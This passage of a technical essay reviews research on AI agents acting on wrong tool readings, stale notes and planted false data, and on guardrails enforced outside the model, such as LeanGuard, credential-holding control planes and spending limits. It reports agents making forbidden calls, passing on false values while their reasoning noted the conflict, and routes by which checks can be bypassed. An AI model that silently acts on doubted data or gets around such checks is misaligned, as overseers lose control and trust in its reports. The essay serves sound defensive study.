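
The right-hand side is the fastest fall in h that the rule allows. The filter computes both sides from the estimated position. The constants k₁ and k₂ reflect how sensitive the calculation is to errors in that position. The subtracted term works like a guard band, but it also grows with the size of the command, because a strong command based on a wrong position can do more harm. When b is zero, this is the ordinary condition.

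The same reasoning applies to spending. Suppose the guardrail computes a remaining budget of $11,000, which could be up to $2,000 too high, and the real price could be up to 10% above the quoted one. The largest safe order is then ($11,000 − $2,000) / 1.1, or about $8,180 at the quoted price. The $2,000 is a fixed deduction, like the k₁ term, while the allowance for price grows with the order, like the k₂ term.

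Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They shifted the measured tilt angle by a constant 0.2. From the same starting point, the vehicle left the safe range with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The result was the same when the tilt estimate came from a camera and a model trained on 800 images. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later ran the method on a real Segway with a stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the guarantee to machines whose motors have limited power. Its method keeps the estimated state inside a shrunken version of the safe set, which ensures that the true state stays inside the full set.

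These guarantees are stronger than a guard band's, since no order or command can cross the limit as long as the bound on the error holds. Dean and colleagues derive a maximum error below which a safe command is certain to exist. Above it, the filter may find no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers often let the filter relax the condition slightly at a penalty, but the strict guarantee is then lost. Similarly, the purchasing agent's budget reading may be so uncertain that no order is safe. The guardrail can then hold every order, or make exceptions and give up the guarantee.

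An error bound is harder to justify for an agent's readings than for a tilt sensor such as a camera, which engineers can test against known angles. A stock count read from a database can be off by any amount if someone enters the wrong unit of measure or queries the wrong warehouse, so a claim that it is never off by more than 40 units needs some other check to support it.

### Choosing among options

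Errors can affect which action an agent chooses, as well as the size of the action. Suppose the agent compares suppliers by estimated return, the benefit it expects from each, and each estimate is off by at most e. The supplier with the highest estimate is certain to be the best only if it leads the runner-up by more than 2e, because its true return may be e lower than estimated and the runner-up's may be e higher.

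For example, suppose one supplier appears to save the company $1,200 and another $900. If each figure could be off by up to $100, the errors could close at most $200 of the $300 gap, so choosing the first supplier is safe. If each could be off by up to $200, the true savings might be $1,000 and $1,100, and the agent would pick the wrong supplier.

The rule needs 2e because one figure can be too high while the other is too low. If both suppliers quote in euros and the agent uses a wrong exchange rate, both figures shift in the same direction and the ranking usually stays the same. The same error could still take the chosen order past a dollar limit, so the agent can pick the right supplier even when the guardrail returns the wrong result.

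Research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, developed this idea before language-model agents were common. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, studied programs that estimate a return for every available action and take the highest. They averaged the estimates over many slightly altered inputs, which makes them change more gradually. They then proved how large an error in the input must be before the choice can change:

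r = (σ/2) × (g(best) − g(runner-up))

Here σ is the amount of random alteration, and g rescales each averaged estimate. Any input error smaller than r leaves the choice unchanged. The division by two has the same origin as the 2e rule. More alteration makes the estimates steadier but also narrows the gap between them, so each task has a best amount. In the video game Pong, the safe radius rose and fell in a regular pattern during play, so the same program could tolerate larger errors at some moments than at others.

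This kind of analysis can flag a fragile choice, but it doesn't determine what to do next. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot still has to act. Given a maximum sensor error, their method calculates the lowest estimated return each action could have and picks the action with the best worst case. If one supplier's saving is $1,200 give or take $600, and another's is $900 give or take $100, the worst cases are $600 and $800, so the method picks the second. When every option has the same possible error, the worst-case ranking is the same as the ordinary one, so the method doesn't change the choice.

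A purchasing agent can wait and get another quote, which a moving robot often cannot do, so a flag is more useful to the purchasing agent. Obtaining the estimates is the harder problem, because the programs in these studies computed a number for every action, whereas a language model may choose a supplier without giving any figures. In that case, the 2e rule applies only if the harness makes the agent list the quotes it compared.

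### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate also tends to be too high, even when the estimates are right on average, since an option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that it can be substantial. With three options of equal true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

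The effect shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the winning estimate is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they lie two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

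When an agent looks for the cheapest supplier, the curse works in the other direction. The lowest cost estimate tends to be too low, which weakens the spending limit. Suppose three suppliers would each charge $10,500 for an order, and the agent's estimates again have a standard deviation of $1,500. A single estimate comes in at or under the $10,000 limit 37% of the time. The lowest of the three does so 75% of the time and averages about $9,230. With 30 such suppliers, the lowest estimate would average about $7,440, which is below even the guarded line of $7,530.

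The size of a guard band must therefore depend on how many options the agent compares. The $7,530 line lets a single $10,000 order pass 5% of the time. If the agent picks the lowest of three estimates for orders that all truly cost $10,000, the rate rises to 14%. To bring it back to 5%, the company would have to lower the line to about $6,820. A guardrail that receives only the final call can't make this adjustment, because the call doesn't include the number of suppliers the agent compared.

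Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected from past experience. Suppose orders of this kind have cost $10,500 on average, and true prices vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of $750. The estimates vary much more than the true prices, so the correction keeps only a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average. The winning estimate of $9,230 becomes about $10,250, so the order correctly goes to the manager.

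The Bayesian correction is much less effective against corrupted readings, and an agent that chooses the lowest price is more likely to act on one. Suppose one quote in a hundred has its decimal point one place too far to the left. An agent that looks up a single price will get such a quote 1% of the time. An agent that compares 20 suppliers will get at least one in 18% of its comparisons, and that quote will almost always be the cheapest. A $10,500 order then appears to cost $1,050. The correction raises this to about $8,610, which is still below the $10,000 limit.

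## Whether agents notice that a reading is wrong

The agent itself could be the first defence against a corrupted reading. If its prompt contains both a stock tool reading of 220 and a delivery note from yesterday that implies 480, the agent might notice the mismatch and query the tool again before ordering anything.

To handle a wrong reading, the agent has to notice the problem, change course (for example, by taking another reading or asking a person), and recover, which here means ordering the 20 units the warehouse actually needs. An agent can notice the problem and carry on anyway, or change course without noticing anything wrong. Noticing is useful to a guardrail even if the agent does nothing more, because a statement like "this count looks wrong" is a reason to hold the order.

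### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan measured these stages separately. He ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service, for 1,920 trials in total. In most trials, one tool call went wrong and every later call worked normally. A separate language model then read the call, its result and what the agent wrote next. It judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without knowing whether there had been a fault. The model's judgment agreed with Kraishan's own in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

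Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% is probably not detection. The three loud faults call for different responses, yet their detection rates were within one percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of the result. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as by checking a fuel level against the size of the tank.

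Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents vary so much that even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Trials with a quiet fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is not clearly different. Kraishan points out that this is only partly reassuring, because the comparison misses cases where an agent reads a wrong value and reports it to the user without changing the environment.

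It is still unclear whether noticing a fault leads to recovery. Agents that noticed a fault recovered in 55.6% of trials and those that didn't in 55.7%, but quiet faults were both harder to notice and easier to recover from than some loud ones. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, though the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

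Three of the six were reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer. Kraishan compared each with the non-reasoning version from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and only the Qwen3 difference was clear under every analysis. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

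### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

An agent can also notice a problem without reporting it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second agent that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code. They changed only the part of the result that mattered for the answer. In one search test, they replaced the name of Germany's current chancellor with that of a former one, Olaf Scholz.

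The false content appeared in the agent's final answer in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summary runs and 35.5% of code runs. Missing knowledge explains only part of this, since models still gave the false answer 56.4% of the time on search questions they had answered correctly without any tool. Agents adopted the planted answer in 12.6% of runs even when it belonged to an unrelated question, such as when the search results named "11" as the chancellor.

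The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models. In the runs where these models passed on a wrong number from the code tool to the user, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and included the correct number 64% to 73% of the time. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content came with a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer, a model that warned far more often than the others. A guardrail that receives only the final call would not detect these doubts, but one that also receives the reasoning might.

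Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three of the models. These could tell correct code results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, so the models had the information internally but often didn't act on it. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the pattern for corrupted results, the models adopted fewer wrong numbers, but only one became more accurate.

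Whether a model accepts a wrong result seems to depend on where the result came from. Six models adopted wrong code results 40.2% of the time when the results came from a tool call, and 1.8% of the time when the same results came in the user's message. But the two conditions also differed in whether the model had tools to call, so the source may not explain the whole gap, and in the search test the source made little difference. In 43 of 309 cases in *ToolGate* (2026), which tests agents that interpret images, a wrong tool output overturned an answer that had been right before the call.

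General distrust of tools would not be a good remedy. Agents call tools because they don't know the answer. The purchasing agent, for example, can't know how many units are on the shelf without calling one. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that deference to tools overwrites strong, correct beliefs but also repairs weak ones.

Yang and colleagues' results on reasoning models seem to contradict Kraishan's. Their Qwen3 reasoning models adopted false content less often than the ordinary versions with all three tools, whereas Kraishan's Qwen3 reasoning model noticed faults 16.6 points less often. This may be because Kraishan scored what the agent wrote right after the faulty result, while Yang and colleagues scored the final answer. A model that resolves a conflict without mentioning it and then answers correctly would score poorly on Kraishan's measure but well on Yang and colleagues'.

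### Warnings in the prompt

The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents to be careful helps. In *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent tool errors, models often accepted the output of a deliberately broken calculator, but a short disclaimer in the prompt improved their detection. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of quiet faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

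Kraishan suggests that the difference lies in the task. *Tools Fail* asked models to judge a single output, while his models had to notice the anomaly partway through carrying out a plan. His test covered one instruction and one model family, so it doesn't show that prompts never work.

Other wording did have some effect. When Yang and colleagues told six models to use further tool calls to verify results that conflicted with other information, adoption of false content fell from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool. The models did no worse when the tools were right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge cut adoption in search further, to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Retraining did no better, as the largest reduction it produced was 4.7 points, with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy.

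He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect from a narrower cue in *SSCBench*. In one test, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a customer's reservation when it has changed nothing. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation back. When the interface cued agents to do so, they read it back in 61 of 115 runs and treated the change as done in 76. Without the cue, they read it back in 18 runs and treated the change as done in all 115. Asking agents for a particular check seems to work better than asking them to be vigilant, though these studies used different models and tasks.

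### Stale figures and old notes

Old data is hard to notice because it was once correct and usually looks fine. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. When the fault was in running a tool, such as a timeout or denied permission, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of the ten scenarios on average. When the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results, they passed between 4.2 and 5.2 on average. In one scenario, three of the five agents reported India's 2011 census figure as the latest number.

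Automatic retries, the usual software fix, raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. They did not help with stale data, where its score went from 4 to 3, because the second query returns the same old figure as the first. The weakest agent used Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and passed 13 of the 40 scenarios with bad data. The best used the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and passed 29. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and recommend treating the finding as a hypothesis.

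An agent can do worse with its own notes than with no notes. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had agents cross a 64-cell grid of safe ice and deadly holes. Each agent had a note about every cell, but the researchers changed a few clusters of cells before the run, which made about 14% of the notes false. The prompt also included a complete, correct map at every step. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a hole.

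| Model | All the old notes | No notes | Notes the model had filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |

The old notes hurt GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the most, but the newer models also died more often with the notes than without them. GPT-4o's fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps and its successful runs 14.5, which is consistent with the agent walking straight into a hole because a note calls it safe.

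All four models were good at finding the false notes when Sun and Zhang asked them to compare the notes with the map. The same gap appeared in the prompt experiments, where models judged an output better on request than in the middle of a job. When the researchers had each model do this check first and then removed the notes it had flagged, most of the extra deaths disappeared (filtered column). Replacing GPT-4o's labels with perfect ones brought no further measurable gain, so its remaining failures had some other cause. Sun and Zhang suspect that it chose its moves poorly.

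In this test the map already contained everything the notes did, so an agent lost nothing by having no notes. But a purchasing agent may remember things it can't look up again, and deleting its memory would lose them.

The check also depends on how the agent receives the current state. When the researchers supplied the map as an image, Qwen3.6 still found nearly all the false notes, but GLM-5.1 found almost none. GLM-5.1 flagged a "safe" note 4.5% of the time when the cell was a hole and 5.0% of the time when it was safe, so the image apparently did not affect its verdict. Its explanations were as fluent and confident as before.

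### Evidence within reach

In *EnvTrustBench*, a benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, agents acted on false information in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, although they could have found the correct information in every run.

The researchers began with 11 work scenarios, such as choosing a backup to restore or deciding whether to replace a password. A generator built from AI agents turned each scenario into a case with files, outside sources, an instruction and a scoring rule. Fourteen combinations of model and harness each ran the case five times. The generator then used a summary of the results to write the next case. Five rounds produced 55 cases.

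As Sheng and colleagues say, the resulting failure rate of 83.3% does not estimate how often agents fail at work. Every case contains a misleading claim, and the later cases depend on how agents handled the earlier ones. If one job in 200 contained such a claim and agents fell for it at the same rate, about four jobs in 1,000 would fail because of it. Nobody has measured how often such claims occur in practice.

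Results varied widely between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's own harness took the false path in 55.3% of its runs, the lowest rate, compared with 88.7% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in 67.3% of runs in Codex and 89.5% in OpenClaw, so the harness matters too.

Even the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was inconsistent. It never took the false path in the database-migration scenario. In one of those cases, it found a downloaded script that purported to authorise the migration. It read the script, worked out that running it would overwrite the decision file, checked the official records, and did not run it. But in the billing scenario, it chose the archived ledger every time.

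### Correcting an answer and undoing an action

Agents appear to do much better in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. It uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs on three models, agents reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1, from 2025, recovered in 94% to 98% of runs depending on the test condition, and Llama 3.3 in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually missed false evidence that was fluently written.

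This kind of recovery doesn't carry over to orders and payments. Only the last answer counts in a quiz, so an agent can believe something false at the third step and drop it at the sixth without losing points. Suppose the purchasing agent reads 220 when the shelf holds 480, orders 280 units, and then finds the correct count. It can still write an accurate final report and pass a test that scores only the report, but the supplier has an order for $7,000 instead of $500. The quiz tools also gave correct results again after a single fault, whereas a broken sensor or a wrong database entry will give the same wrong value each time the agent checks.

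Recovery is also much rarer when the agent has to repeat a particular call. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks twice with each of seven models. In the second run, he changed one detail of the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. For example, a request for London's weather went out as a request for Manchester's. The agent could still notice that the result was for the wrong city and ask again.

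Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the second run made at least one call and every call was valid, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across all pairs, agents failed 286 tasks they had previously got right, and in 157 of those they never repeated the call with the correct detail. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their harness didn't specify which parameters each tool takes, which partly explains the high error rate in the untouched runs.

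A model can also appear sceptical because it isn't running its tools. In an earlier version of Gurram's analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of the altered calls. It rarely ran a tool, and instead wrote the call and an invented answer in the same message, which left few calls to corrupt. Gurram has withdrawn the earlier conclusion.

Task completion scores also miss some of the damage. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used faults copied from production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed as successes.

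He and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the word "recovery" and report prevention, revision and repair separately. Prevention means that the agent never acts on the false value, revision means that it later stops believing the value, and repair means that it undoes the effects. In 27 of the airline runs, the agent treated the reservation as changed and only afterwards saw the true record. By the end of 26 of those runs, it no longer endorsed the false claim. This counts as revision, but a customer who has already heard that the new flight is booked may have left for the airport, and only prevention helps when an action can't be undone.

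### What a planted fault can prove

All these experiments plant an error and count how often agents act on it. He et al. argue that this count can mean different things, depending on what information the agent had. If the agent had already seen the true record, it failed to weigh the evidence. If it could have found the record with one query, it failed to check. If it had no way to find the truth, the test shows only that errors spread, and scepticism could not have revealed the right value.

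To separate these cases, the researchers used only faults that an agent could have discovered in time by normal means, and recorded what the agent saw in each run. They tested five models in simulated shops and airlines, with faults in 1,191 runs. In the main airline comparison, agents relied on the false report of a changed reservation in 101 of 141 runs (72%). They had seen the true record beforehand in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The 72% figure therefore mostly reflects agents that hadn't looked at the true record before relying on the report.

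Another of their faults moved the return date of a round trip to before the outward flight. Both dates arrived in the same tool result, so agents could have detected the error by comparing them. Agents still used the impossible date in all 149 runs, including those with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. A date comparison in the booking software would have caught the error every time.

This distinction changes how to read the other experiments. Sun and Zhang's agents had the correct map in the prompt, so they failed to use evidence they had. Kraishan's quiet faults include both detectable and undetectable errors. An agent can recognise a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity, but it can't tell that an account balance is 30% too low if nothing else in the run mentions the balance. Some of the 41% of quiet faults that agents missed were perhaps impossible to catch, though we can't tell from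 his design how many. The damage to a company is much the same either way, but the remedy differs. A better model may catch the impossible fuel level, whereas catching the wrong balance requires a second source.

The scoring is also uncertain. When a program checked each answer in Gurram's pairs of runs against the simulated data, it found that errors rose by 22.0 points. A panel of language models, which had a description of each task but not the correct answer, found a rise of only 2.5 points. In about half the cases, the best automated judge that He and colleagues applied to their full human-reviewed sample identified the exact step at which an agent first relied on a false value.

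### Newer models

Many of these figures come from models that are a year or two old, and newer models do somewhat better in some cases. Yang and colleagues ran a subset of their search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted the false answer about half the time, compared with an average of 68.0% for the 14 models in the main test. On questions the models could answer without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%, compared with 56.4% in the main test. The comparison is rough because the questions weren't all the same.

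Models of the same generation differed widely in He and colleagues' airline test. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation back before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs and repeated the false claim in only one. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, read it back in time in 2 of 25 runs and repeated the claim in all 25. Claude Sonnet 5 read it back in time in 1 of 27 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of 30.

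None of these experiments covers the models released in the last months of 2026, and the gap between Luna and Terra is a reason not to guess how those models would behave. Only one of the two seems to check a result before relying on it. A company that switches models could therefore lose that check even if its tools and instructions stay the same.

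## Fixed limits enforced outside the model

Agents overlook many wrong readings, so a company may want a safeguard that works even when the agent misses the error. The usual choice is a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as the $10,000 limit on the purchasing agent. A false stock count can lead the agent to propose an $11,950 order, but it doesn't affect the code that checks the order against the limit.

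The argument that such a rule keeps an agent safe whatever it reads has four premises:

1. Every call that can change something passes through the check.
2. The model cannot change the check.
3. The facts that the check uses are true.
4. The rule matches what the owner wants.

If all four premises hold, no call the owner would forbid can take effect, however mistaken the agent is. This conclusion follows logically, so only the premises are open to dispute.

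### Control over every call

A reliable way to force calls through a check is to keep credentials away from the agent. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for managing cloud servers in which the model can only submit structured requests, each with a reason. A separate control plane holds every credential that can change anything. When it approves a request, it creates a credential that covers that one action and expires afterwards. If the agent writes a script that contacts the cloud provider directly, the script has no credentials to log in with.

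This addresses many of the 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues list. A background process may still escape the check, but it can't place an order without a login. The protection fails if anyone leaves a working credential within the agent's reach, such as a supplier password in an old configuration file. He and Yu say that their guarantees don't extend to systems with any route to execution that bypasses their control plane. The control plane stopped all 2,500 unsafe requests in a simulated test, but every request in that test went through it, so the test didn't cover bypasses.

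A check also has to work out what a call will do. In Sankar and colleagues' attack tests, *LEANGUARD* stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effect. Almost half were general shell commands. A company that wants full control over its agent's actions may have to do without such flexible tools.

An agent can cause harm without making a call. In the same tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guardrail, and it allowed no call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount. A corrupted reading can cause the same kind of harm if the agent repeats it to a customer.

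### A check the model cannot change

A policy in the agent's prompt is not a fixed limit enforced outside the model, because the model decides how to apply it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a separate check makes. They built test cases for ten kinds of rule, including caps on amounts and bans on opening other people's records. Every violation used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so a list of forbidden tools would have caught none of them.

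An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke one when it had no policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. A separate guard, a smaller model that the researchers trained on such cases, let violations through in about 8%. The agent cannot edit this guard, but the guard can misjudge a call. Shang and colleagues recommend it for policies that nobody has turned into code, and note that companies that have complete coded checks can use them directly.

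*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, gives a detailed design for a coded check. An isolated process holds the policy, the spending counters and the key that signs payments, all in storage that the agent can't write to. The process accepts a new policy only with the owner's signature, and raising a spending limit also requires a fingerprint or face scan on the owner's phone.

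Designers usually assume that the enforcing software is sound. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, treats the model as unreliable rather than malicious and assumes that the host application and the enforcement code are trustworthy. These assumptions are reasonable for corrupted readings, since a wrong stock count gives an agent no reason to attack its guardrail.

A bigger worry is that an agent may be able to change a record the rule depends on. Suppose the purchasing agent can update supplier records, and it marks an unapproved supplier as approved after misreading an email. The supplier's limit rises from $1,000 to $10,000, although nobody has changed the rule. So the owner has to guard write access to those records as carefully as access to the rule.

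### How LeanGuard decides

*LEANGUARD* is the most fully developed example of a fixed rule outside the model. When the agent proposes a tool call, a software adapter takes a snapshot of the backend (the database that holds the official records) and extracts the facts that the rules need. Text in tool outputs never counts as evidence. If the agent reads on a web page that the customer has already approved a purchase, the guardrail ignores that text and checks for a recorded confirmation of that exact purchase.

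The policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. A permit marks an action as belonging to an authorised class, and the guardrail denies any action without one. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The guardrail allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (no error occurred)

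For the purchasing agent, a permit rule could allow it to order parts, a requirement could cap each order at $10,000, and a forbid rule could block orders from suppliers under investigation. Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, one could require the agent to have looked up the stock within the past hour.

The "no error" condition makes *LEANGUARD* deny calls when data is missing. Without it, if the list of suppliers under investigation failed to load, a program could find no match, treat the supplier as in good standing, and allow the order.

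Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language separately from the program that evaluates it, then proved in Lean that the two agree for every possible history of events. This gives an admission theorem that any call the program allows satisfies the policy as written. The system runs a call only after the program returns "allow". This prevents forbidden changes in practice only if every consequential call goes through the guardrail and observations "faithfully reflect" the environment.

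Their customer-service tests covered a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with agents running on five Qwen models. Unguarded agents carried out 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 runs. Seventeen calls broke a rule about the order of events, such as acting before identifying the customer. Fourteen conflicted with the current state of the records, and three were actions the policy never allows. One call is counted twice because it broke two kinds of rule. The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

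*LEANGUARD* brought this to zero, though agents completed slightly fewer tasks. Two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, left violations in 22 and 36 runs, neither clearly different from the 28 without any guardrail. The comparison favours *LEANGUARD*, since its own rules defined what counted as a violation. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their zero holds "by construction", because the system runs only the calls it admits. The test's main finding is that agents break such rules in about 2% of ordinary runs (the 33) when nothing stops them.

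### Whether the facts are true

The proof covers the step from the facts to the verdict, but not the step from the world to the facts. Suppose the company adds a requirement that an order must not exceed the shortfall:

quantity ≤ 500 − stock in the snapshot

The shelf holds 480 units, but the agent is working from a count of 220 and proposes to buy 280. Whether the guardrail stops the order depends on where the error arose.

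| Source of the false 220 | Stock in the snapshot | Order for 280 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreported the tool's output | 480 | Denied |
| The agent used an old count from its prompt | 480 | Denied |
| The agent queried another warehouse | 480 | Denied |
| A clerk typed 220 into the database | 220 | Allowed |
| The shelf sensor that feeds the database failed | 220 | Allowed |

Using the snapshot is better than trusting the agent's figure because it catches errors that arise between the database and the order. In the last two rows, the theorem still holds, and the guardrail correctly classifies an order for 280 as satisfying the policy, given a stock of 220.

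The premise is easier to defend for some facts than for others. The approval system's record settles whether a manager has approved an order, because the record is the approval. A stock count, however, can differ from what is on the shelf. Rules about permissions and past approvals are therefore more reliable than rules about quantities and prices, though even an accurate snapshot can go out of date before the call runs.

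False facts can reach a guardrail's rules through its supporting software. In the customer-service tasks in the *LEANGUARD* tests, the guardrail stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because the supporting software had trouble with the precision of prices. The system denied those calls because the faults were detected. An undetected fault in the same software would have supplied a wrong price, and the rules would have used it.

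The other problem was that a language model sometimes recorded customers' consent wrongly. The model stood in for the confirmation screen on which a customer would approve a purchase. In one example, its record left out the customer's payment limit. The guardrail allowed the calls because it had a matching confirmation on file. Sankar and colleagues found these cases when they audited 88 runs that another language model had flagged. What they proved does not cover the step that turns free conversation into consent records.

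Other designs make similar assumptions. In *AgentPolicyForge*, the attacker writes the user's request but can't alter the policy, the tool descriptions or the state shown to the guard. The 8% failure rate therefore applies to a guard with accurate information, and it might be much higher if the stock count were forged. *Agenra* (2026), another monitor with a core verified in Lean, assumes that external tools behave as expected and that declarations of where data came from are accurate. It checks that an approval exists and prevents its reuse, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer was right to give it.

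### Whether the rule is the right one

Formal rules have an advantage here because an owner can test their consequences before using them. In *Tether* (2026), the owner describes a bad state, and the system either finds a sequence of permitted actions that leads to it or tries to prove that none exists. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. The search can expose rules that work for each action but fail over several, such as a per-action authority limit with no overall budget. For the policy in its benchmark, *Tether* has proofs that every finite sequence of permitted actions preserves seven safety properties from any starting state.

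The owner still has to think of each bad state in advance. A proof that no order exceeds $10,000 doesn't help if the company is mainly worried that the agent will buy unneeded parts. Translating a policy from English into code can also drop requirements. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand, ending with 45 rules in 583 lines. The proofs can't reveal a mistake in that translation. Their audit found requirements that the rules didn't cover, including a limit on the total extra data a telecom customer could add, so agents could exceed that limit without breaking any coded rule.

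A system can have this kind of gap and still get a perfect score in a test. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports experiments in which the enforced policy matched the test's answer key. The paper notes that a rate of 0% unsafe actions therefore shows that the system enforced the policy it was given, not that it can discover unsafe actions.

An incomplete rule can still be useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small Python checks on tool arguments and database state. The checks raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because some of the blocked calls would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

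### What a limit guarantees without true facts

A limit on spending can still protect a company whose stock counts, supplier records and forecasts are all wrong. The only fact it needs is the amount. If it applies to the amount really transferred, then

total loss ≤ number of actions × limit per action

and, if there is also a budget,

total loss ≤ budget

With a limit of $10,000 per order, 20 orders can cost up to $200,000. A monthly budget of $40,000 caps the month's total, whatever the agent believed when it placed the orders. The number of actions matters because agents can repeat them quickly. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning budgets and describes how a loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. A budget stops such a loop, but a limit on each action does little because each attempt costs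 too little to reach it.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) formally states the guarantee that accepted costs can't add up to more than the budget, provided the check comes before the payment and no cost is negative. The second condition matters if the budget counts refunds as negative costs, since a false record of a $5,000 refund would let the agent spend $5,000 more than it should.

A spending limit caps only the payments that go through the check. If the agent reads a stock count that is too high and orders too few parts, the company may run out and lose sales, and no spending limit caps that loss.

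The source of the payment amount also matters. *AESP* reads the amount from the payment it is about to sign, not from the agent's description, and sends any payment it can't interpret to the owner. Each limit is in the currency or token of the payment, so the check needs no exchange rate or market price. The drawback is that there is no overall cap, so an agent with limits in three currencies can spend up to the limit in each.

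The purchasing agent's rule is weaker because it applies to the cost listed in the order, which a wrong price can make far too low. A limit on the payment itself, such as a bank instruction to release no more than $10,000 for any order, would stop a larger payment, though the company might still owe the supplier the money. Khan acknowledges a similar weakness in his budget software, which caps the charges that the model provider reports and so limits the actual bill only if those reports are accurate.

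Even a limit on the true amount allows wrong actions below it. The agent that buys 280 units for $7,000 instead of 20 units for $500 is still within its limit. The guarantee is therefore much more useful when a company sets the limit at a sum it could afford to lose than when it sets it at the size of the largest order it expects.

### The limit Lobstar Wilde didn't have

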